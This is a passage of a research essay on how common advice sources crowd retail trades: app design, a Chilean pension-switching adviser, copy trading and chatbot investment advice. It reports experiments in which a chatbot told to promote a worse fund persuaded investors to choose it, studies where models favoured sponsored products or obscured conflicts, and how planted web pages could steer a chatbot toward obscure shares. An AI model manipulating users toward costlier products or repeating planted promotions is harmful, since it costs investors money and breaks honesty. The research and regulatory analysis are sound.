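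Retail trading can therefore make markets better or worse, depending on who trades. Like the earlier outage study, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the app from the effect of who uses it, because traditional brokers have more experienced clients as well as different interfaces.

Friedman and Zeng (2021), in *Retail Investor Trading and Market Reactions to Earnings Announcements*, found that prices responded less to surprising company results when brokers' outages kept retail investors away, mainly at smaller companies with less information available about them. Retail investors may have been helping prices reflect the news, though a stronger response is an improvement only if prices would otherwise have moved too little. In *Retail Option Traders and the Implied Volatility Surface*, Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022) found that implied volatility, the amount of future price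 movement that an option's price allows for, fell overall during outages. It fell especially for the kinds of options that retail investors buy most, so their demand had apparently been making those options more expensive.

### Changing the apps

Robinhood stopped publishing its holder counts in August 2020. *The Public Availability of Robinhood Holdings Data and Market Quality* mentions concerns that sophisticated traders were using the counts. This ended the best public record of what the app's customers were buying.

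Robinhood's best-known change to its app was removing the confetti that, since 2016, had fallen on customers' screens at moments such as their first trade. Massachusetts regulators criticised the confetti in a December 2020 complaint, according to Finextra, and members of Congress attacked the app's game-like features after the GameStop episode. Robinhood then replaced the confetti with floating geometric shapes, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood drops the confetti, but advisers aren't convinced* (2021).

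No one seems to have directly measured how replacing the confetti with another animation affected trading, but the experiments suggest that the effect was small. Confetti and badges together raised trading volume by about 5 percent, and Gathergood and colleagues cite a French laboratory experiment in which confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on risk-taking. The replacement may have had even less effect, since it only swapped one animation for another. Confetti also doesn't direct users to particular shares, so removing it is unlikely to reduce crowding. Changes to notifications and lists of popular shares look more promising.

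American regulators have not adopted a general rule on app design. In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive technology to influence customers, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The SEC plans highlighted in Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* concern executive pay, brokers' records and cryptocurrencies. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in mid-2026 for its view of AI agents that trade or give advice through retail brokers.

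Britain relies on the Consumer Duty, a broad obligation in force since July 2023. The FCA says trading apps must design and test their services so that customers can make informed decisions. Firms should also avoid features that exploit customers' psychological biases, but no specific feature is banned. In a 2025 review, the FCA found that all the firms it examined knew they should use notifications responsibly, though some did too little to check whether customers understood high-risk investments. Awareness is a low standard, and the review doesn't show that customers now trade differently.

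The European Union has focused more on brokers' incentives. A 2024 law bans payments from trading firms to brokers for customers' orders, with the last national exemptions ending on 30 June 2026. Such payments give brokers a reason to encourage frequent trading. But the ban doesn't stop an app from showing everyone the same list.

In Canada, according to Mondaq, the OSC's 2022 report suggested that regulators consider limiting points for trading, although no rule then prohibited game-like features as such. The OSC has since tested whether similar techniques can help investors by having more than 4,000 Canadians build hypothetical portfolios. Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* reports modest gains in diversification. Spreading money over more companies makes each investor safer, but it would reduce crowding only if people didn't all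 add the same companies.

OSC's *Gamification Revisited* also encourages trading platforms to test their own features on customers. A broker could hide the list of popular shares from a random half of its users, then compare how concentrated each half's purchases were. Outside researchers have had to infer the effect of such lists from a $300 million cutoff, but a large broker could probably measure it within weeks.

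## What happened when thousands of savers followed one adviser?

Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded"), an advisory firm founded in Chile in 2011, is the clearest case before chatbots of a single common source moving a market. Unlike an app's list of popular shares, which leaves people to decide what to buy and when, the firm told subscribers when to move their pension savings from shares into bonds or back, and many did so within days.

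Chilean workers must pay 10 percent of their income, up to a ceiling, into a personal retirement account. Private administrators invest the money. Each had to offer five funds, ranging from fund A, which held the most shares, to fund E, which held almost only Chilean bonds and cash. Savers could request a switch on any day. The system held about $150 billion between 2011 and 2014, including nearly 30 percent of the Chilean shares available for trading, so a large switch between funds was bound to affect the stock market.

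### From an email to a billion-dollar order

Subscribers initially paid about $20 a year and received each signal by email or on the firm's website, with little explanation. The firm never disclosed its method, but it tended to recommend shares after a good week for shares and bonds after a good week for bonds. Da, Larrain and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences of this advice in *Destabilizing Financial Advice*. An earlier draft, *Coordinated Noise Trading* (2016), concentrates on the first 15 signals, in which the firm always recommended switching everything between funds A and E.

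The firm usually sent its signals after the market closed. A saver who filed a request that evening switched at the prices from two days later, and the administrator completed the switch on the fourth business day. If savers asked to move more than 5 percent of a fund on one day, the requests beyond that limit had to wait in a queue.

After the firm became known on social media in early 2012, each signal typically moved $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10 to 20 percent of a fund's assets. If savers moved $2.5 billion from fund E to fund A, the administrators had to buy about $395 million of Chilean shares, because those shares made up 16.9 percent of fund A and 1.1 percent of fund E. That is nearly twice the roughly $205 million that the whole Chilean stock market traded in a day.

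*Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Aldunate, Da and colleagues, 2023) follows the firm for longer, covering 82 signals up to February 2020. On average, a signal to switch fully from fund E to fund A brought fund A about $700 million on the fourth day alone, and the estimates imply a total of about $1.9 billion over ten trading days.

Most of the people involved had modest savings. Switches that matched a signal came from accounts holding about $22,500 on average, compared with $39,500 for other switches. By 2020 the firm had 130,000 subscribers. If their accounts also averaged $22,500, they held about $2.9 billion in total, less than 2 percent of the money in the system.

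Aldunate and colleagues count 45 percent of all switches between 2014 and 2020 as consistent with the signals. That figure probably includes many coincidences, because they counted switches made within about two weeks of a signal, and by 2018 the firm was sending a new one roughly every two weeks. The largest flows are stronger evidence that savers followed the signals, since nearly all came just after a signal and went in the recommended direction.

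### What happened to prices

Da and colleagues compared Chilean shares with world share prices after each of the 15 signals, reversing the sign when the advice was to sell. On the first trading day, Chilean shares moved 1.06 percent in the recommended direction. The effect lasted about eight days and disappeared within 15 days, which suggests that it came from buying and selling pressure rather than real information about Chilean companies.

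Because the firm followed recent trends, prices might have moved the same way without it. When Da and colleagues allowed for earlier returns and economic conditions, the first-day effect fell to 0.77 percent but remained significant. They also estimated the firm's apparent rule and applied it to 2003 through 2006, before the firm existed. The rule would have produced 17 signals, and no significant price change followed them. The effect of the real signals more than doubled between the first seven and the next eight, as one would expect if a growing audience caused it.

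Buying 1 percent of the available Chilean shares would have raised prices by about 2 percent, according to a rough calculation. An average flow of $2 billion required the administrators to trade about $340 million of Chilean shares, or 0.5 percent of those available, and prices moved by 1.06 percent.

The administrators spread their trades over about two weeks, but the largest price change came on the first day. Da and colleagues suggest that the administrators may have begun trading before the switches took effect, and that other investors bought ahead of them. The first-day effect was concentrated in signals to buy shares, which fits this explanation because short selling is difficult in Chile. So some professionals probably added to the price pressure at first, much like the short-term traders in Pedersen's model.

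Bond prices also moved in the expected direction, but only slightly, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. Fund E kept about 16 percent of its assets in cash, compared with 3 percent in fund A, so it could pay people who were leaving without selling as many bonds.

The signals also moved the peso, though the firm does not seem to have intended this. Fund A held about 75 percent of its assets abroad, so its administrators had to buy foreign currency when savers joined and sell it when they left. Aldunate and colleagues found that a signal moved the peso by 0.59 percent against the dollar over a few days. *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market*, by Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde, also found significant pressure on the peso and greater volatility around switches that followed advisers' recommendations.

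### The cost to other savers

From mid-2012, funds A and E held more cash, and fund A replaced some Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and are easier to sell. Cash usually earns less than shares over a working life. Savers in the same fund shared this cost even if they had never heard of the firm.

Da and colleagues estimate the loss from holding the wrong amount of cash as

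½ × risk aversion × (volatility)² × (deviation from the ideal amount)².

With a risk aversion of 5, a volatility of 20 percent and a deviation of 10 percentage points, this gives a loss of 0.1 percent. They call that a monthly loss, but 20 percent is more typical of shares' yearly volatility than of their monthly volatility. If the 20 percent is yearly, the loss would be about 0.1 percent a year, which is small for each saver but adds up across billions of dollars.

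The limit on daily switching may also have encouraged savers to rush out of funds. If savers ask to move 20 percent of fund A on the same evening, those at the back of the queue wait up to four extra days, while the administrators' sales may already be pushing down the fund's value. A saver who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave early, even if she thinks the advice is worthless. In the published article, Da and colleagues say that this incentive made the flows larger.

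The limit probably wasn't the main cause, though. Aldunate and colleagues report daily flows of up to about 3 percent for fund A as a whole, which is below the limit. They think the limit mattered mainly at small administrators. One of these, Modelo, had unusually young customers, who responded much more strongly to the signals.

### Did followers gain?

The firm's advertising made its record look excellent. Someone who followed every signal from July 2011 to March 2014 would have earned 26.5 percent, compared with 15.8 percent in fund A and 21.0 percent in fund E. But the first signal came shortly before a large fall in share prices, when the firm had hardly any followers. Someone who started with the fifth signal, in March 2012, would have done worse than someone who stayed in either fund.

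Aldunate and colleagues found that the strategy trailed fund A in six of the eight years after 2012. Most of the yearly differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a lack of skill is stronger than the evidence for harm. As with finfluencers, an adviser who starts with a run of luck can attract followers who stay long after it ends. Chile had several similar advisers, which made it more likely that at least one would start well.

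Followers also got slightly worse prices because so many of them switched at once. They switched at the second day's prices, after Chilean shares had moved by about 1 percent. Chilean shares were about 17 percent of fund A, so this cost a follower nearly 0.2 percent of the savings switched if prices then returned to normal. The move in the peso would have added to the loss.

### How Chile stopped the switching

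Chile's pension regulator was already warning about frequent switching in 2013. A law passed in April 2021 brought pension advisers under supervision, and the country's pension and financial market regulators issued joint rules that July (CMF, 2021). Felices y Forrados closed that year because it could not meet the new capital requirements, which Aldunate and colleagues say the authorities introduced largely to drive such advisers out of the market. The trade publication FundPro instead attributes the closure to requirements to register and hold insurance.

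In July 2023 a court found the firm guilty of false advertising for using "only the best historical returns" and fined it about $40,000. The case was under appeal at the end of that year. At its 2020 level of 130,000 subscribers paying about $3 a month, the firm would have collected the amount of the fine in roughly three days.

In April 2027 the government will replace the five existing funds with ten age-based ones, and savers will be able to switch only their voluntary savings, according to Cooperativa's *Se aproxima el fin de los multifondos de pensiones y su reemplazo* (2026). Osvaldo Macías, a former head of the pension regulator, told the broadcaster that people who switched had lost money or earned less than if they had stayed put. The change will stop any adviser from moving mandatory savings in this way, but savers will also lose the ability to choose a fund that suits their circumstances.

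### When an app makes the trade for you

Followers of Felices y Forrados had to read an email and file a request, but copy trading removes both steps. A user of a platform such as eToro picks another trader, called a leader, and sets aside money to follow them. Whenever the leader trades, the platform makes the same trade for every copier at the same moment, in proportion to the money each has set aside. If copiers have set aside $5 million to follow a leader who puts 1 percent of their own portfolio into a stock, the copiers together buy $50,000 of it.

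Copiers concentrate on a few leaders. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports that in May 2018 the most popular 5 percent of leaders accounted for 61 percent of all copying relationships on ZuluTrade and 93 percent on eToro. Most platforms pay leaders for being copied. Platforms also usually let users rank leaders by past returns, which favours leaders who took big risks and got lucky.

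Apesteguia and colleagues tested how this affects risk-taking in an experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg. The students first chose between lotteries, which showed how much risk they liked. They then chose one of four assets, each starting at a price of 100, and could sell it at any point over 40 periods. In a crash, the price fell to 50 and stayed there. The table uses the rules in the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), and its last two columns are calculated from those rules.

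| Asset | Price change per period | Chance of a crash by the end | Average final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0% | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | 0% | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 33% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 80% | 118 |

Asset D was therefore a poor choice for anyone who disliked risk and planned to hold it to the end, but it could produce very large gains.

All the students then chose again. A group of 80 repeated the task, and 32.5 percent of them picked D. Another 48 first saw a list of the first group's earlier choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top, and 48 percent picked D. The remaining 48 saw the same list but could also press a button to copy someone's next decisions, and 65 percent of them either picked D or copied someone who had picked it before. Judging by their lottery choices, only one of those 48 liked risk enough to want D.

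Seventeen students used the copy button, and twelve of them chose the top earner. People who had avoided risk in the lotteries were more likely to copy, although the link was weak in some statistical tests. They may have thought following a successful person was safer than deciding alone.

The copying group nevertheless earned the most on average, but this was luck. The top earner switched to the much safer asset B and did well with it, which the copiers could not have known in advance. They had handed over so much control that one person's change of mind gave twelve others a completely different investment.

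The published version of *Copy Trading* concludes that copying leads to excessive risk-taking, and that the option to copy adds to the effect of seeing others' success. The evidence for the effect of seeing others' success is firmer than the evidence that the option to copy adds to it. With only 48 people in each group, a difference as large as that between 48 and 65 percent would arise by chance about one time in ten. The students' choices also didn't affect the assets' prices, so the experiment can't show how copying affects a market.

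### One instruction at one time

GameStop's buyers needed other buyers to hold their shares too, but a saver who trusted Felices y Forrados would have switched pension funds even if she had thought she was its only subscriber. An investor whose account automatically copies another trader's trades doesn't even need to know that a trade has taken place.

The timing matters as much as the number of followers. If 100,000 savers each move $20,000 on the same day, they move $2 billion. If they spread the same switches evenly over 250 trading days, they move $8 million a day, which the Chilean market could easily have absorbed. An adviser who always recommends the same fund may have a huge following but cause no surge once followers have joined that fund. The surge comes when the adviser changes the recommendation and everyone hears at once. A company could similarly change the advice many people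 receive at once by changing the standing instructions behind all of a chatbot's answers.

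## Do people act on a chatbot's investment advice, and who can steer it?

A change in a chatbot's instructions can move money only if people ask it about investing and then trade on its answers. Many people do ask. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American retail investors by the financial news site Investing.com, 62 percent said they used AI in their investment decisions (Financial News, *I Bought What ChatGPT Told Me to Buy, and It Paid Off*, 2026). In a survey of 836 retail investors in Britain, published in July by the polling firm Opinium, 54 percent had used AI to get information about investments, and 43 percent said they would use it when deciding where to invest (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026).

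Such surveys count people who ask what a dividend is as AI users, along with people who ask which share to buy. Narrower questions produce lower figures. The trading platform eToro found that about 30 percent of investors were using AI to manage their portfolios. Investing.com and eToro both serve active investors, who may be keener on new tools than most savers. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) had already found that nearly half of 2,175 retail investors used generative AI. Blumberg (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that, among Americans in general, more than half said in a 2025 survey that they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40 percent had worked with a human adviser.

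How the advice turned out is much harder to learn from surveys. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026) reports a survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19 percent of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That figure leaves out everyone who gained, and people can lose $100 in shares even on sensible advice. Success stories are no better as evidence, because people who lost money have less reason to publicize it. The South Korean actress Byun Jung-soo drew wide attention by saying in a travel video that she had bought shares on ChatGPT's recommendation and already recovered her original stake.

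### What investors ask

Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than 1.7 million stock-related questions asked on one of China's largest AI platforms. About 40 percent of these users asked a single question about stocks, and only 8.5 percent asked more than 20.

People usually began by asking for a stock tip or how the market was doing. Those who kept using the chatbot went on to ask about a company's accounts, the likely effect of a news event or how a company compared with its competitors. Few asked for a summary of a company's official filings, although chatbots do that well. Users reacted badly to long, complex answers and better to short ones with a clear opinion, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, an article about the research. A company that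 trained its chatbot to please these users would therefore have a reason to make it sound more decisive than the evidence justifies.

Questions about a company rose around events such as earnings announcements, but surged only once the events made headlines. So news coverage still determined which companies people asked about, and when. This matters for crowding because a chatbot that sends no alerts can still advise thousands of people about the same share on the same afternoon.

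Ecker and colleagues also found that a share's abnormal return tended to be higher on days when answers about it were more positive, especially if users had given the answers a thumbs-up or shared them. Good news could explain both. If a company reports good results at 10 a.m. and its price jumps, people who ask about it at 11 will get positive answers because the news is positive. Positive answers and a high return will then occur together even if none of those people trades. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, says that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence on trading. Shares that drew many questions also tended to have more informed trading and to be harder to trade, which important news could explain as well.

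### From the answer to the trade

To find out whether people act on a chatbot's advice, researchers need to see both the conversations and the brokerage accounts. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, obtained both from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform where users link their brokerage and retirement accounts. Mezzi added an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data contain about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers and several years of the users' trades and holdings.

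Only 3.5 percent of users' questions were about buying a fund, but 18 percent of the assistant's answers recommended one, according to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an account by Baldinger's doctoral supervisor. When the user hadn't mentioned a particular investment, about 90 percent of the recommendations to buy were for funds. Many were index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index at low cost and have been recommended by finance professors for decades.

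Within ten trading days, users acted on 36 percent of the answers that recommended buying something. That is a high rate for financial advice, but the chatbot can't have caused all of those purchases. Someone who already puts $500 into the same fund every month and asks whether to continue will appear to have followed the advice. Most answers also didn't recommend a purchase. If 18 percent did, and users acted on 36 percent of those, about one answer in 15 was followed by a matching purchase.

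Baldinger therefore looked at how people's purchases changed when they began to use the assistant. Because people started at different times, she could compare new users with those who had not yet started, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose index funds rise from 33 to 43 percent of purchases among new users, and from 33 to 35.4 percent among the others over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between these increases, 7.6 percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as a fall in the market.

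Her actual estimate was 7.6 points, or about 23 percent of the earlier level. The shift towards index funds appeared in the month new users started, with no earlier trend, and was still there nine months later. The company-specific part of their purchases' price swings, which investors can avoid by spreading their money, fell by 11 to 14 percent. They also chose investments with lower fees.

Baldinger measured the benefit by the drop in return loss, the expected return that someone gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a well-diversified one with the same risk. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for people whose portfolios were less diversified to begin with. On a $100,000 investment, that would be worth about $430 a year on average, or $1,010 for the less diversified group. These are expected gains from a financial model, not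 realized profits.

The gains also come from spreading money across investments rather than picking winners. Financial News describes a test of stock-picking strategies based on language models, covering more than 100 shares from 2004 to 2024. Trading frequently on the models' signals did no better than buying and holding. Someone who asks a chatbot which share will rise next week shouldn't expect the benefits that Baldinger found.

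### Why people followed it

Retail investors have ignored plenty of advice to buy index funds, and Gupta attributes the assistant's success to answers that drew on the user's own portfolio. A chatbot with access to an investor's accounts can be more specific than a leaflet that recommends diversification. It can point out, for example, that six of her eight stocks are in technology companies, that they all fell together last spring, and that a particular fund would reduce that risk.

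Users were more likely to follow answers with more of this portfolio-specific reasoning. References to other personal details, such as the user's preferences, had no detectable effect. Newer models that can handle longer texts made better use of the portfolio data, which strengthened the pattern. But the personal answers were not randomly assigned. People who ask detailed questions about their holdings may get more specific answers and may also be closer to trading already, so the link probably overstates the reasoning's effect.

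Experiments also suggest that people are willing to follow investment advice from a machine. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and they followed ChatGPT's more often. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, those who could use a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested than those who had only a search engine.

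### A month with different instructions

The comparison of new and future users could still mislead, because people may start using an assistant in the same month they decide to put their finances in order. They would then have bought more index funds even without it. A change that Mezzi made for its own reasons helps rule out this explanation.

In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the assistant's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, which users don't normally see. The new version encouraged the assistant to name specific tickers, the short codes under which shares and funds trade. Mezzi withdrew the change in January 2026. The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18 percent to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions and fell by 8 percentage points afterwards.

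This is a natural experiment because the advice changed for a reason unrelated to what users wanted. People already using the assistant in November got different answers in December and bought different things. The effect vanished when Mezzi restored a more cautious prompt, which a sudden wish among users to tidy up their finances can't explain.

The evidence is imperfect because the change lasted about a month, and December is when many Americans rearrange their investments for tax reasons. Purchases also didn't move in proportion to recommendations. Recommendations rose by 15 points and later fell by 27, but funds' share of purchases moved by 8 points each time. It would therefore be hard to predict how much any given change in the prompt would affect purchases, even though the direction is clear.

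Mezzi apparently asked only for more specific answers. The money went into funds because the underlying models tended to recommend them when they had to name an investment. An operator can therefore influence where its users invest without intending to favor any investment, or perhaps without noticing that it does.

A new system prompt works more slowly than an email from Felices y Forrados because it reaches each user only when they next ask a question. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each invest $500 a month. An 8-percentage-point shift would redirect $40 million a month, or about $2 million per trading day, which is little for a large index fund but could be a lot for one small company's shares. Headlines can also lead many users to ask about the same company at once. If half of them did so on the same day, the new instructions would affect all their trades at nearly the same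 time.

All these results come from one platform whose customers chose to join it, link their accounts and ask for advice. These customers may care more about diversification than the typical customer of a trading app, and someone who opens a chatbot to discuss a meme stock may get a different kind of answer. Baldinger served Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it. Mezzi itself benefits from looking useful, and its *Investing insights & market education* advertises a "15% edge", citing a study from Baldinger's university. These concerns affect the system-prompt result least, since it comes from a comparison within the same platform.

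### Two funds, one of them always better

Mezzi's users mostly moved towards investments that economists consider good for them. Greubel and colleagues tested the effects of bad advice in an online experiment with 3,700 people in April and May 2026. 2,300 participants were investors, and the rest played human advisers or banks.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into an index fund each period, between 15 and 100 units. Only then did they see two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent of the final value. Someone who invests x units each period ends up with

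(x − charge per purchase) × (1 − final charge) × growth of the index.

The growth is the same for both providers, so it doesn't affect which is better. With x = 100, provider A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units to grow and provider B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. With x = 40, provider A leaves 34.6 and provider B leaves 33.0. Provider A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units and provider B for anyone investing 67 or more, whatever the market does and however much risk the person likes. Choosing the other provider is therefore a mistake, which is rarely so clear with real investments.

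Most investors then discussed the choice with an adviser. For some, this was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it the investor's amount and both sets of charges, and told it to promote one provider, chosen at random, without suggesting any arguments. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99 percent of the time. For other investors, the adviser was a person who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

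| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Paid lay person | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without any advice, 63.7 percent chose correctly. The neutral chatbot therefore raised that figure by nearly 24 points or lowered it by 29, depending only on one line in its instructions. If q is the chance that the chatbot promotes the better fund, the proportion of investors who choose correctly is

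87.2q + 34.4(1 − q),

which exceeds 63.7 only if q is above about 55 percent. A chatbot that promoted funds at random would leave people slightly worse off than no chatbot at all.

The chatbot clearly influenced investors more than the lay advisers did. The lay advisers did less damage when they promoted the worse fund and less good when they promoted the better one. Some may have struggled with the arithmetic or felt bad about misleading a stranger. The professionals came closer to matching the chatbot. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the worse fund was being promoted, the difference between the professionals' 38.4 percent and the two chatbots' combined 34.8 percent could easily be chance. So it isn't clear that the chatbot was better than professionals at selling a bad product.

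### Why a warning did not help

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. They still followed its advice as readily as others followed the neutral chatbot's. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the bank label changed the proportion choosing correctly by only 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The label could still have helped modestly, but by far less than the 29 points needed to undo the harm.

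The warning left out the size of the bonus and which fund triggered it, so investors couldn't tell which way to correct the advice. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy and offset some of the suspicion. A more specific label might work better, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose more sponsored products, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

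Financial literacy didn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Among people who invested 67 units or more, who tended to be more financially literate, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 percent did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of this group may not have worked out the answer, since the familiar rule of thumb of choosing the lower percentage charge happened to be right for them. The same rule would explain why only 28 percent of those who invested less chose correctly without advice. They gained the most from good advice, with at least 74 percent choosing correctly when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

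Most investors sent their adviser only one message, so the chatbot did not wear them down over a long conversation. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 and the humans' 4.7. Differences in these ratings accounted for most of the gap in success, although the gap partly reappeared when the researchers also controlled for features such as tone. Ratings by another company's model gave similar results, which matters because a model may favour text like its own.

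The stakes were very low. Choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units per period about 6 pence on average, so there was little reason to check the chatbot's reasoning with a calculator. People might be more careful with their pensions, but an extra fund cost of half a percent a year is also hard to notice, and over 30 years it would reduce a portfolio's final value by about 14 percent.

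Investors were only slightly less satisfied after bad advice. They rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, a company would need roughly 150 ratings after each kind of advice to detect that difference reliably, so a single customer could not notice it.

### Operators, advertisers and planted content

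The company that writes the system prompt has the most direct control over a chatbot's advice. Mezzi's change shows that this control can affect real trades, and Greubel and colleagues show that it can be used to promote bad products too. Several companies may share this control. At Mezzi, the AI companies supplied the models and Mezzi wrote the instructions. When customers connect an outside chatbot to their brokerage account, the broker may have no say in what the chatbot recommends.

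Such connections are becoming more common. The German bank Scalable Capital is the first in Europe to let customers link their investment accounts to chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. Among American brokers, Robinhood keeps the AI in a separate account, Interactive Brokers lets it advise but not trade, and Public built its own agent. A separate account limits how much a customer can lose through bad advice. But any chatbot that can see a customer's holdings has the material that Mezzi's users seem to have found most convincing. Gupta expects AI companies and financial apps to compete for that data.

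Advertisers can pay for influence without writing any instructions. It matters whether the payment buys a labelled space next to the answer or affects the answer itself. Greubel and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which commercial incentives led language models to favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. Influencers hide paid promotions too, but their posts are public, so an investigator can collect them and compare them with a leaked price list. Because a chatbot makes its recommendations in private chats, an outsider would have to ask it the same questions many times, with and without the sponsor's product among the options, and compare the answers.

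People with no connection to the company can also affect the chatbot's answers by publishing material that it later repeats. Gupta thinks the assistant's tendency to recommend index funds may come from Reddit, where many enthusiasts have praised them for years. If sincere users can influence a chatbot's recommendations this way, a promoter who posts under many names might do the same.

Steering a chatbot with planted pages should be much easier for obscure investments. If a promoter publishes 50 favourable pages about a company, they make up about 0.5 percent of what a chatbot could draw on when 10,000 other pages discuss it, but half when only 50 others do. The price of an obscure investment is also easy to move, as in a pump and dump. Persuasion bias may make the promotion more convincing, because someone who reads a tip on a forum and then gets it from a chatbot that drew on the same forum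 may treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence.

### What existing rules cover

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, offers more protection. Greubel and colleagues interpret it to mean that a chatbot is generally giving investment advice when it uses someone's circumstances to recommend a particular fund. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, check that the fund is suitable and manage conflicts of interest. Recommending only a provider, as the chatbot did in their experiment, may not count as investment advice.

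MiFID II also forbids firms from paying staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. A chatbot doesn't earn commission, but an operator can bias its recommendations in the same way with a line in the system prompt. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies. In the United States, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough to meet that duty. The SEC has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would breach it.

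These duties depend on what kind of firm gives the advice. They clearly apply to a bank's chatbot, but it is less clear whether they apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about shares. The American College's *AI Financial Advice You Can Trust* (2026) describes research by Azish Filabi and colleagues on conflicts of interest in AI advice that existing regulations may not fully cover.

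Because disclosure did so little, Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves. Under their proposal, a firm should not recommend a product that always leaves the customer with less than another offering the same benefits, unless it documents a reason specific to that customer. In their experiment, someone investing 100 units would be left with 89.2 by provider A and 91.2 by the alternative, so the check would block provider A. Herweg also calls for regular monitoring and audits in a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026).

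This kind of check would work well for index funds that differ only in their charges. It would rarely help with individual shares, because no share is certain to do worse than another. It also covers only one customer at a time, so if a chatbot told a million people to buy the same small company's shares in the same week, every recommendation could pass.

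## Do chatbots give everyone the same advice, or tell each user what they want to hear?

A chatbot might give everyone the same advice or adapt it to each user. It could adapt to a user's circumstances, as a good adviser would, or to their opinions, as a flatterer would. Both kinds of adaptation should make users' trades less alike if the users differ. To test whether chatbots adapt their advice, researchers have mostly sent them large numbers of questions and compared the answers.

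### Which shares chatbots recommend

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) have asked chatbots from four competing companies for share tips every day since August 2025. Some requests were for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year, and others were to manage an existing one. The models were ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

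All the chatbots favoured a few big technology companies whose shares had recently done well. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about 20 shares and put 18 to 20 percent of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini's median portfolio held only 4.5 shares. Chipmakers made up 41 percent of the portfolios on average.

The recommended companies had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company, and Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention mainly drives the recommendations. But the recommended companies were also about 15 times as large as the average, and big companies get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effects of attention and size.

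Crowding into very large companies distorts prices less than crowding into small ones, as the Robinhood data showed, but it is risky for the people who follow the advice. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that all the models "expose users to undiversified idiosyncratic risk", the risk that one company or industry does badly. The portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 1.7 percent over six months. They beat similar shares by only 0.6 percent, which could easily be luck. Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that Nvidia later fell 47 percent between 7 October and 20 November 2026. Someone with 19 percent of their portfolio in Nvidia would have lost about 9 percent of the portfolio's value from that fall alone.

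In the actively managed portfolios, ChatGPT 5.0 replaced about 3 percent of its holdings a day and Claude about 9 percent. This turnover could cause a surge of trading only if many users received the same replacements on the same day.

### A different question gets a different answer

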